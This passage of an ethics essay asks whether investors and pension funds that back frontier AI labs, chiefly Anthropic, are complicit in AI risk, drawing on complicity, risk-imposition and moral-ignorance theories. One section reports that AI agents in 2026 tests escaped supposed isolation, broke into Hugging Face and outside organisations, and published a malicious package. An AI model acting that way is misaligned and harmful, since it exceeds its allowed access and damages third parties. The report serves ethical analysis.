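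Investors' blame seems to depend more on how much they contribute to a lab than on how many other people's free choices separate them from it. Venture partners use their own judgement, so an endowment can't predict what they will buy. The manager of an index fund has almost no discretion, and anyone who buys a fund that tracks the whole American stock market can predict that it will end up owning the large listed labs. Fewer free choices therefore separate the index saver from the lab, yet she seems less to blame than the endowment because she contributes less. The fund spends her few hundred dollars mostly on shares that other investors are selling, whereas the endowment's $50 million may help to pay for a lab's computers.

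Kutz's claim about representatives fits a saver who picks her own fund, but fits workplace pensions badly. Smith points out that trustees often choose the manager, and that members may be unable to find out who the manager is or what she is buying for them. It is hard to see how a manager can be the members' chosen representative if they don't know who she is.

The claim fails altogether when saving is compulsory. Smith gives the example of Singapore, where she says the law makes citizens invest part of their salaries in the state's investment corporation, now called GIC. The actual arrangement is less direct, because workers pay into the Central Provident Fund, which lends the money to the government at interest, and GIC manages much of the government's pooled reserves. Workers have no choice under either description, and Smith compares their position to duress.

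She is surely right that they aren't to blame, but distance isn't the reason. Suppose the government made every citizen buy ten shares in a lab directly, with no fund or manager in between. The citizens would be just as blameless.

Unlike the workers, who had no say, GIC chose Anthropic freely and knew what it was buying. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’* that GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic in three funding rounds in less than a year, and co-led one of them. GIC says it has also helped with the company's infrastructure and expansion abroad. If Anthropic is doing wrong, GIC can't pass its responsibility up to the workers, and investing on someone else's behalf doesn't reduce it.

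### New York City's letter to Anthropic

In an October 2026 letter to Dario Amodei, Mark Levine, who had succeeded Lander as comptroller, urged Anthropic to delay its stock-market listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. "Instead of proceeding headlong with its IPO, the company should focus its energies" on the risks, he wrote, as quoted in CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

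At the time, the city's pension funds held a very small stake in Anthropic through private equity funds. Levine's office told Agence France-Presse, whose report ran in Daily Sabah, that the stake was about $7 million out of the funds' $330 billion total. The funds provide benefits to more than 750,000 people, so the stake came to roughly $9 per person, out of about $440,000.

But the city also tracks the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. Once Anthropic went public and joined the index, the funds would "automatically become long-term investors", a spokesperson said. If a tenth of 1% of their money then ended up in Anthropic, their stake would grow to $330 million, or $440 for each member.

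Levine's argument was partly financial. He warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). A trustee could make that argument without thinking that shareholders are complicit. Levine had made a similar attempt in May 2026, when he and two other pension officials objected to SpaceX's planned governance in a joint letter, which the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026) describes. SpaceX listed the following month.

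Anthropic contacted Levine in response to his letter, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) noted on 16 October, but the talks had produced no result by then. The day before, the company had announced that it was giving METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the same access to its systems as its own staff. This was a first step towards safety commitments that Anthropic had made in September, so Levine can't take credit for it. He repeated his warning in early November, as Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* reports. Anthropic went ahead with the IPO on 19 November and enlarged the offering to meet demand.

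The funds may soon hold a larger stake. FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 3000, has allowed very large companies to enter its indexes within days of listing, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic’s Call for A.I. Nonproliferation*. But the S&P 500 still requires newly listed companies to wait at least 12 months.

### Who chooses what an index fund holds

The spokesperson's word "automatically" suggests that nobody at the city will have decided to own Anthropic. That is true of the particular purchase, because FTSE Russell's rules determine when the company enters the index and the manager then has to buy it.

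But New York City chose to follow FTSE Russell's index. Suppose a man tells a bookshop to send him every book that tops a newspaper's bestseller list. The newspaper compiles the list, but he buys the books. We might excuse him if a vile one arrived without warning, but if he knew a month in advance that it was coming and left his order unchanged, he has in effect chosen it.

The trustees are in the same position as that man, and they had plenty of warning. Large pension funds can ask a manager to track an index with certain companies left out, so the boards could vote to exclude Anthropic. Levine sits on those boards, and his staff advise them. Before his election he said that the comptroller has "outsized influence" over the city's investments. He therefore had much more power over whether the city would own shares in Anthropic than over whether Anthropic would list. The trustees may have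 good reasons not to exclude it, since leaving out a very large company could cost the members money and trustees have a legal duty to look after the members' interests. But keeping Anthropic would still be a choice that the trustees would have to defend.

The index provider plays a smaller but not trivial part. When FTSE Russell adds huge companies to an index within days of their listing, investors at the listing know that index funds will soon have to buy. They may therefore pay more for the new shares, which brings the lab more money. But the rule applies to every large enough company, whatever it makes, and it has an effect only because trustees and savers have decided to follow the index. In any particular fund, the main choice belongs to the trustees who adopted the index. A saver who picks an index fund for herself makes that choice instead, although she can't ask for one company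 to be left out.

### Investing through a fund in order not to know

Most savers who don't know what their funds hold have never looked, which may well be excusable on Lepora and Goodin's account. Investing through a fund to avoid finding out is harder to excuse.

Suppose the head of an endowment suspects that a lab is cutting its safety tests. Investing in the lab directly would embarrass him, so he commits the money to a venture fund that is likely to back it and asks the partners to report only the fund's total returns. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, criminal courts in Britain and the United States can treat a defendant who strongly suspected the truth, and deliberately avoided confirming it, as if he had known it. The moral case for treating the endowment head the same way is strong, because he foresaw where the money would probably go and his instruction only limited what the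 partners would tell him.

On balance, he seems at least as bad as someone who invests with full knowledge. He may be better in one way, since his embarrassment suggests that he cares at least a little about the people at risk. But he has also made sure that he won't hear about it if the lab becomes more reckless, so he will never be prompted to object or to stay out of the partners' next fund, whereas an investor who knows what she owns can still change her mind. The extra link in the chain counts against him because he put it there to avoid responsibility.

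We can tell the two kinds of ignorance apart by asking what an investor would do if her fund started emailing her a full list of its holdings. A busy saver would probably ignore the email or glance at it. An investor who would move her money to a fund that didn't send the list is responsible for not knowing.

### What a saver with no choice of fund could owe

A worker whose pension comes with her job, and who can't choose how it is invested, isn't to blame for what the fund buys. She may still have some obligation if she believes that a lab the fund invests in is endangering people.

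The least demanding duty is to speak up. Labour representatives sit on New York's pension boards, so a city employee who belongs to a union can ask it to raise the matter there, which takes an hour or so. One request is unlikely to change a vote, but it is one of the few things she can do, and trustees who never hear from their members can reasonably assume nobody minds. It would be far too much to expect her to resign and lose her pension over a $9 stake in Anthropic.

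Smith thinks shareholders should give up what they gain from a company's wrongdoing, but it is less clear that a retired teacher has any gain to give up. The $9 is only an average, and she doesn't own it. New York City's main pensions depend on a member's salary and years of service, so if Anthropic's shares double, her cheque stays the same. The city may be able to put less into the fund, which would mainly help taxpayers.

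A worker with a 401(k) owns her savings, and they grow if a lab in her index fund does well. Smith would ask her to give up any part of that growth that came from wrongdoing, because she chose to take part in the stock market. That reason doesn't apply to someone whose government or employer made the choice for her. If a forced saver is obliged to give her gains to the people a lab has harmed, the only reason can be that she holds them and they came from wrongdoing.

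## Complicity in a risk when no catastrophe has happened

Investors can be complicit in a lab's risk-taking today only if exposing people to a danger wrongs them even when nothing comes of it.

In at least one case, exposing someone to a risk seems to wrong them even though no harm results. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. She points the revolver at her and pulls the trigger once, but the gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. The housemate never finds out, so she isn't frightened, and her life goes exactly as it would have gone anyway. Almost everybody thinks the woman wronged her housemate, but philosophers disagree about why.

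### Is a risk itself a harm?

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that being at risk is itself a harm. As Bowen explains her view, people want not to be at risk, and a person's life goes worse when she doesn't get what she wants. The shooter frustrates her housemate's desire for safety even though the housemate is asleep.

Bowen's main objection is that we usually want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury. He borrows the example of Dan, who hopes for snow so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never gets to the slopes, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, the housemate wanted to avoid the risk because she didn't want to be shot. Nobody shot her, so by this argument the risk did her no harm.

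Bowen also shows that counting risk as a harm gives implausible totals. Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance, and the shock itself counts as 100 units of harm. If risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the first victim suffers 50 units and the second 25, even if neither gets a shock. If both get one, their totals are 150 and 125, although the shocks were identical. Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the shock makes the first victim only 50 units worse off than she would have been without it, and the second 75. An identical shock would do more harm to the person who was less likely to get it, which is hard to believe.

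If Finkelstein were right, a reckless lab would already have harmed billions of people, and its shareholders might already owe them something on Kutz's account. If Bowen is right, there is nothing to repair yet. Scheuerman (2024) takes a similar view of the law in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*. Courts are divided over lawsuits by people who have suffered no injury, such as buyers of a product with a defect that hasn't shown itself. She argues that risk alone doesn't set back anyone's interests and that courts shouldn't award compensation for it.

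### Risk as a loss of options

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) accepts that an unrealised risk does no material harm but thinks it can still reduce a person's autonomy. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps on the trap, stepping there is no longer an acceptable option, so whoever laid it has narrowed other people's choices.

According to a 2013 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Oberdiek doesn't show how a risk reduces someone's autonomy if she never notices it. The sleeping housemate wasn't choosing anything when the shooter pulled the trigger. Bowen adds that babies and people with advanced dementia don't make autonomous choices, yet it would be just as wrong to play Russian roulette with them.

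Oberdiek concedes that not every risk narrows people's options. A trap in a remote forest doesn't narrow the options of someone who works in a city. Danger from AI doesn't quite fit this comparison, because it would threaten people wherever they went and doesn't close off any particular path. Someone who takes the danger seriously may decide not to have children or not to save for retirement. Those losses are real, but they come from knowing about the risk, and a neighbour who had never heard of it wouldn't suffer them.

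Bowen concludes that the shooter's act matters morally although it did no harm, but it is hard to explain how serious the wrong is on this view. Many theories measure the strength of a right by how much its holder suffers when someone violates it, and the housemate suffered nothing. Lepora and Goodin's formula also requires a figure for the badness of the principal's wrong. We could use the harm the act threatened, discounted by its probability, but that figure would not measure anything that has happened to anyone.

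### Hansson's fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks people have a right not to have others expose them to risk, and asks when other considerations override it. The right can't be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly increases the chance that a resident will die. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) discusses the worry that such a right would forbid almost everything.

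In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) considers several rules for when we may expose other people to risk. If we allowed any risk whose total benefits outweighed it, a polluting factory could endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gained enough. If we allowed only risks that benefit the person exposed, anyone could stop strangers from driving past their house. He therefore allows people to exchange risks. For example, you and I each accept the danger from the other's car. I may also live near a factory whose products only you use, while you live near one whose products only I use.

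An exchange can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society where the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only if the risk belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

On this rule, a lab can't justify itself to a farmer in a poor country by pointing out that AI will make the world richer. She bears as much of the extinction risk as the lab's shareholders, so the lab would have to show that she gets a fair share of the benefits. The lab might say that new medicines will eventually reach her, which is possible, but nobody has promised them to her.

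The rule is attractive, but it may bring back the paralysis it was meant to avoid. If every person has to benefit, one person who stands to lose could block a vaccine factory. If only most people have to benefit, the rule starts to resemble the weighing of totals that Hansson rejected. He calls his proposal preliminary and says it needs to be more specific. It is hard to judge a frontier lab by the rule until someone defines a fair share.

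### What the investor is complicit in

Suppose a neighbour lent the shooter the revolver, knowing about the game she planned. If the shooter wronged her housemate by pulling the trigger, the neighbour is complicit in that wrong even though the chamber was empty. Similarly, if a lab has wronged people by exposing them to a risk, its investors can already be complicit in that wrong.

It is harder to call an early investor complicit, because a lab in its first year may not have built anything dangerous. If it hasn't, the investor has contributed only to the chance that the lab will later put people at risk.

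If imposing a risk is itself a wrong, the lab commits that wrong when it releases a dangerous model, and participants can be accountable for it under Kutz's account. Otherwise, they are not accountable for anything until the harm occurs.

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what could be expected beforehand. They deliberately ignore whether the wrong went on to occur, because morality is supposed to tell us what to do and we have to act before we know how things will turn out. They could therefore assess a seed investor on the day she invested, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe followed.

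Lepora and Goodin's approach has the odd result that the investor's blame stays the same even if the founders lose interest and go into another business, although nobody has then committed a wrong for her to be complicit in. It would be more natural to blame her for being willing to contribute to one. But their approach has a large practical advantage. If the worst happened, nobody would be left to assign blame, so a theory that assigns blame only after the outcome would never hold anyone responsible for it.

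### Two careless financiers

Suppose two fund managers each put $100 million into a different AI lab without reading its safety reports. The managers are equally careless, and the labs are equally reckless. One lab's model shuts down hospitals in several countries and patients die, while the other lab avoids a catastrophe by luck. Whether the first manager deserves more blame is a question of what philosophers call moral luck, where our judgement of a person seems to depend on things she couldn't control.

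We often judge people by the results of their actions. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. If Adam had stepped off the pavement, Beth would have killed him, and most people would condemn her far more severely, even though she would have driven in exactly the same way.

Judging decisions only by their results leads to some conclusions that hardly anyone would accept. Hansson imagines an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before one very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She leaves it alone and it holds. Judged only by the result, she did the right thing.

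Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) describes a case in which the right choice is certain not to have the best result. Ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts, and they are equally likely to be in either. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine either way. We ought to close the third gate, even though one of the others would have saved everyone. Parfit says that when we assign blame, we should likewise ask what a person had reason to believe. By that standard, the two fund managers are equally to blame.

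I think this is right about how much blame they deserve, but the outcome still matters. On Collins and de Haan's distinction, the managers may be equally blameworthy while the first is to blame for more, because people died as a result of what she helped pay for. She may also owe their families something that the second manager owes nobody. Smith points out that we hold people responsible partly to deter or encourage certain conduct and partly because they deserve it. Deterrence gives us no reason to treat the second manager more leniently, since that manager could make the same investment again.

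A disaster can also be evidence that the danger was greater than the second manager's supporters claimed. That would be a reason to think worse of both managers, but not to treat them differently from each other.

### Can we count an investor's expected deaths?

Suppose a lab adds a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and an investor has supplied 0.1% of its capital. These figures are only an illustration, since experts disagree widely about the risk. It is tempting to calculate as follows:

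- 1% × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths
- 0.1% × 80 million = 80,000 expected deaths for this investor

The second line assumes that a person is responsible for a share of a joint result equal to her share of the input. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, calls this the share-of-the-total view and rejects it. Philosophy Now retells two of his rescue cases. In one, four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty other people by himself. His share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so on this view he should leave, even though the hundred would then die. In the other, a fifth person joins a rescue that would have succeeded without him, so his share is 20 lives even though his joining saves nobody.

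Parfit thinks we should ask what difference the act makes. For our investor, that could be far more or far less than 80,000 expected deaths. If there was a 2% chance that the lab couldn't have built the model without her money and nobody else would have built it, her investment adds 1.6 million expected deaths. If the chance was one in a million, because other buyers were ready to buy the same shares, it adds 80. We can infer very little from her 0.1% stake about which figure is closer.

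When we count in this way, different people's figures needn't add up to the total. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debate won by two judges' votes to one. The winning speaker and both judges who voted for him each made the difference, although there was only one victory. Similarly, a lab's chip supplier, its chief scientist and its main backer could each have been indispensable. Each could then correctly be said to account for all 80 million expected deaths, but it would be a mistake to add their figures together.

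Dividing a large danger into shares also makes it look harmless. Spread over the world's population, the investor's 80,000 expected deaths amount to a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each person. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for disregarding a risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A thousand investors with equal stakes could each say they had stayed within the 1 in 100,000 threshold. Together they would have exposed everyone to a risk of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times more than almost any proposal allows.

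Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm, even if its own effect is tiny or would have happened anyway. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an unnoticeable amount, but together they cause agony. His argument answers investors who say that their own money makes little difference or that someone else would have supplied it.

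By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. In the later draft he says that we never need to appeal to what people do together, and that the mistake had been his own. An act consequentialist, who judges each act by its results, can work with the expected effects of single acts. This approach still condemns the torturers if each adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, but it doesn't condemn an investor who certainly makes no difference. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Ben Eggleston's view that Parfit's earlier position commits him to saying that merely taking part can matter, and that this is inconsistent with his reasons for rejecting shares. Kutz would readily accept that taking part matters, and his theory doesn't require us to work out how much risk the investor herself added.

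Even the figure of 80 million can mislead. Expected deaths are a good guide to seat-belt laws, because there are so many accidents that the actual toll will be close to the expected one. Hansson points out that this reasoning fails for a unique event. The lab will kill nobody or everyone, and there won't be repeated trials to average out the two outcomes. He concludes only that we don't have to rank such risks by multiplying probability by deaths, not that we should ignore probabilities.

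Adding to the expected number of deaths also isn't the same as killing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one off without checking whether anybody is below. The second act is bad, but it differs from the first in more than the probability of hitting someone. A careless investor resembles someone who sold the second thrower the brick.

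### When the risk might be permissible

A lab could accept all these figures and still say it is doing nothing wrong. If it expects its research to save 100 million lives through better medicine, that outweighs the 80 million expected deaths, and the project is acceptable by the usual standard of risk analysis.

Hansson thinks that standard is incomplete. He describes a gas leak at a chemical factory, where the manager can either send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but a reasonable manager might refuse because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one man. AI doesn't single anyone out like this, since extinction would kill everybody, so the unfairness would lie in who gains. A patient with an incurable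 cancer might gladly accept a 1% risk in return for a cure, while a healthy child has much more to lose and much less need of the cure.

Labs also argue that if they don't build a model, someone more careless will. Suppose a rival's model would have a 3% chance of killing everyone. If our lab, with its 1% risk, takes the rival's place, it prevents 160 million expected deaths. But if both labs go ahead and the dangers are independent, the total risk rises from 3% to about 4%, and it rises further if our lab's presence causes the rival to hurry. A safer lab therefore reduces the risk only if it replaces its competitor or persuades it to take more care, and a lab that claims to do either needs evidence.

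Finally, a lab may say that it is breaking no law, which counts for something. Driving is a fair exchange of risks largely because the law requires drivers to pass a test, obey speed limits and carry insurance against injuring others. If the law set similar requirements for AI, a lab's compliance would be a good reason to think it was treating people fairly. But the absence of a prohibition is much weaker evidence of fairness, especially for a new technology that legislators are still trying to understand. One country also can't accept the risk on behalf of people elsewhere who face the same danger. And although a driver's insurance usually covers the damage she does, no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on this scale.

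### The break-ins of July 2026

Smaller harms have already happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A week later, OpenAI found that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

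These cases have victims, so nobody has to decide whether an unrealised risk is a harm. The principal wrongdoer would be the lab, not the AI agents, if we assume that today's agents can't be blamed. The lab's wrong would be carelessness, such as testing software that can hack without making sure it couldn't reach the internet. An accident alone doesn't prove carelessness, because even a careful company can have one.

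An investor would also need to have contributed to the careless testing and to have had some reason to expect it. General funding for training these models did help make the break-ins possible. But someone who invested in 2023 could hardly have foreseen a fault in how a lab would set up a test three years later. A large investor who had heard that the lab was neglecting security, and gave it more money without asking about the problem, would be much easier to blame.

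People who bought new shares in Anthropic's November listing could be complicit only in a later break-in, and only if the lab stayed careless and they had reason to know it. The disclosures make it harder for them to claim they didn't know. But if Anthropic has since corrected its testing, their money may not support any further wrong.

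## Does disagreement about AI risk excuse investors?

William Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner who is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have told him it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages, puts his trust in Providence and stops suspecting the builders of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

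Clifford, an English mathematician, holds the shipowner guilty of the emigrants' deaths. The shipowner sincerely believed his ship was safe, but "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He came to believe it by stifling his doubts when he could have had the ship inspected. Clifford thinks the shipowner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

An investor who has heard that a frontier lab may be endangering people, and has persuaded herself that it isn't, looks rather like the shipowner. But she can point out that a surveyor could have told him whether the ship was sound, whereas people who have studied AI for years still disagree about how dangerous it is.

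### Three excuses

An investor who pleads ignorance might mean any of these:

1. She didn't know the facts. For example, she had no idea that the lab's models could help someone build a weapon.
2. She knew the facts but didn't think the lab was doing wrong. She may accept that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and think that the prospect of curing cancer justifies it.
3. She held a view that plenty of informed and reasonable people also hold.

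Ignorance of the facts is the least controversial excuse. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) gives the example of Anne, who poisons Bill by spooning cyanide into his coffee, thinking it is sugar. If the mistake isn't her fault, we don't blame her. Philosophers are much more divided about people who know what they are doing but wrongly think it is right. An investor who points out that reasonable people agree with her is arguing that her mistake, if she made one, wasn't her fault, rather than claiming a further kind of ignorance.

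None of these excuses helps an investor who privately thinks the lab is reckless. She might say that nobody can know this while experts disagree, and Lepora and Goodin do require a complicit person to know about the wrong or be at fault for not knowing. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a plausible argument that lacking knowledge doesn't excuse someone who believes her act is wrong. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea. He bought it from a chemist notorious for passing off sugar as arsenic, so he has poor grounds for believing it is arsenic and doesn't strictly know that he is poisoning her. When she dies, he is as guilty as if he had known.

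### Does blame require an earlier, knowing fault?

When people are to blame for their ignorance, it is usually because of something they did or failed to do earlier, which the philosopher Holly Smith calls a benighting act. A fund manager might throw away a lab's safety report unread and then invest, unaware of the problems it described. We blame him for investing because we blame him for throwing away the report.

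Rosen and another philosopher, Michael Zimmerman, trace this reasoning further back and reach a startling conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out their argument, which would apply to the fund manager as follows:

1. If he did wrong by investing but didn't realise it, he is to blame only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
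2. He can't choose his beliefs directly, so he is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from an earlier act for which he is to blame, such as throwing away the report.
3. He is to blame for throwing it away only if he knew at the time that he shouldn't, or is to blame for not knowing.
4. If he didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier fault, and so on, until we find something he did while fully aware that it was wrong.

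If there is no such act, he is blameless. Often there won't be one, because few people think "I ought to read this report" and then deliberately bin it. Most are busy and assume it contains nothing important. On this view, most careless investors would escape blame, as would many careless surgeons.

Clifford's shipowner would probably still be guilty, since Clifford says he "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into his belief. But a shipowner who did the same without noticing would be innocent, which is hard to accept when he had the same warnings and the same emigrants on board.

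William FitzPatrick avoids this result by asking what we could reasonably have expected of the person. His example is Mr Potter, a businessman based on the villain of *It's a Wonderful Life*, who considers his ruthless business practices acceptably aggressive. FitzPatrick blames Potter if his mistake comes from vices such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity, even if he never noticed them. Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect Potter to think again, because from his own point of view he has no reason to. This objection has less force for investors in frontier labs, because the labs' own chief executives have told them that the technology is dangerous. That gives investors a reason to think again that they should recognise.

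Harman goes further than FitzPatrick, because she blames even some ruthless businessmen who have been neither lazy nor arrogant. She describes one who is troubled when his brother criticises his practices. They discuss it at length, and he concludes that the economy does best when companies maximise their profits. Harman thinks he is still to blame, since we have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on our actions. One explanation she suggests, building on Nomy Arpaly's work, is that a person who gets these truths wrong cares too little about what matters morally, such as other people's suffering.

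This sounds severe, because months spent studying the ethics of AI might not excuse an investor who reached the wrong answer. But Harman makes an exception for false moral beliefs that rest on an innocent mistake about the facts. Much of the disagreement about frontier AI is about facts, such as how likely a model is to escape human control. If an investor carefully and honestly concludes that the risk is negligible, neither Rosen nor Harman would blame her for investing, even if she is wrong.

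Rosen might excuse an investor who believes the risk is 5% and wrongly thinks it acceptable to impose that risk on everyone, but Harman generally wouldn't. Harman's explanation is convincing if the investor would take the risk for profit, because she plainly cares too little about the people she is helping to endanger. It is less convincing if she would take the risk to cure diseases, since she may care a great deal about people but have weighed the risk badly against the benefits.

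### What follows from disagreement

If informed people disagree with an investor, she has good reason to be less sure of her own opinion, but she can't just act as if the most convenient opinion were true. Harman, developing a point of Alexander Guerrero's, describes Alice, who thinks the powder in her spoon is as likely to be cyanide as sugar. She puts it in Bob's coffee anyway, and it is cyanide. Alice didn't know that, but she is clearly to blame, and we don't need to ask how she came to be unsure. Rosen has since accepted this.

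An investor who says that the experts disagree is therefore admitting that she is more like Alice than Anne. Her odds may be much better than Alice's, though. Suppose she thinks the sceptics are three times as likely to be right as the experts who are worried. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at zero, and the worried experts put it at 20%. Her own estimate should then be:

(0.75 × 0%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 5%

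So although she mostly agrees with the sceptics, she should believe there is a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. The shipowner could hardly have let the emigrants sail without repairing the ship if a surveyor had given him those odds. The investor could bring her estimate down to one in 5,000 by giving the worried experts only one chance in a thousand of being right. But it is hard to be that confident when so many informed people disagree.

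Guerrero argues for restraint when we are unsure whether an act might do serious harm. Applied too widely, this would rule out almost everything, because some thoughtful person objects to nearly every industry, from meat to banking. The argument is more plausible if we also consider how serious the possible harm is, how credible the objectors are and how much we would give up by avoiding the act. On these grounds, restraint is more reasonable for an investor than for a government deciding whether to ban AI research. The government might do serious wrong either way, since a ban could delay cures. The investor can usually buy something else, and hardly anyone thinks she has a duty to buy shares in a lab.

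A one-in-twenty chance of disaster is a reason for care, but care doesn't always mean refusing to go ahead. The shipowner could have repaired the ship and then sent it out. Similarly, a large investor might invest only on the condition that the company improves its safety testing, although someone buying a hundred shares could not.

Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876* recounts that Clifford's essay drew sharp criticism from the start and helped to prompt William James's *The Will to Believe* twenty years later. James argued that we may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence, for example when we need confidence to succeed at something difficult. A lab's founder may need that kind of faith to attempt safe AI at all, and an investor may say she needs it to back him. This is a fair defence of people who stake their own money or careers, but it is much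 less persuasive when they also stake the lives of people who don't share their faith. Clifford himself thought we often have a duty to act on probabilities rather than wait for certainty, partly because acting is how we get better evidence.

### What the experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most detailed recent evidence, from a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic,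 according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did similarly serious damage to democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if companies and governments carried on as they were. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance. Their estimates for four of the most serious risks were:

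| Risk | Chance of catastrophe on current practices | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| A race between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These estimates include disasters far short of human extinction, such as a wave of cybercrime that costs $100 billion, about a twentieth of Anthropic's value when it listed, but kills no one. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from an earlier forecasting tournament of a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. In tournaments that used stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, forecasters estimated a chance of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

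The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general. People often study a risk because it worries them, and some of these experts had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They also found that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, which can't be seen from the averages. An average of 20% could come from a panel where everyone says 20%, or from one where half say 1% and half say 39%.

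An investor could therefore reasonably think the estimates are too high. But if the true chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities were a fifth of the experts' figure, it would still be about 4%.

The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about investors. The closest group they asked about may be suppliers of computing and data, whom the experts considered much less responsible. Investors might take a little comfort from this, but Saeri and colleagues point out that disagreements about responsibility depend largely on values, such as how much weight to give indirect causes, and that more data won't settle them.

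The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, which would leave time to deal with problems as they appear. Other sceptics point to predictions that failed. When chatbots became popular, for instance, some scholars feared that AI-generated falsehoods would destroy democratic institutions, but this didn't happen in the many elections of 2024. Sceptics also argue that a technology's effects depend on laws, markets and how people use it, so we can't predict disaster from the software alone.

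These are good reasons to distrust anyone who is certain of catastrophe, but if the future is as hard to predict as the sceptics say, a confident forecast of safety is suspect too. Gradual adoption also can't protect anyone from harm that begins inside a lab, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly", NPR reports. It also said it couldn't assure investors that its safeguards would be adequate, that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, or that nobody would get around its restrictions.

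An investor could dismiss this as boilerplate. American companies have to tell investors about significant risks, and their lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss they were warned about. An airline might mention crashes in its prospectus, but few people think that buying its shares makes someone complicit in endangering passengers.

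But we know that airline crashes are rare, regulators inspect the planes, and passengers choose to fly. None of this is true to the same degree of catastrophic risk from AI. Amodei has also given similar warnings in public when securities law didn't require them, so a buyer has good reason to think the company's warning is sincere.

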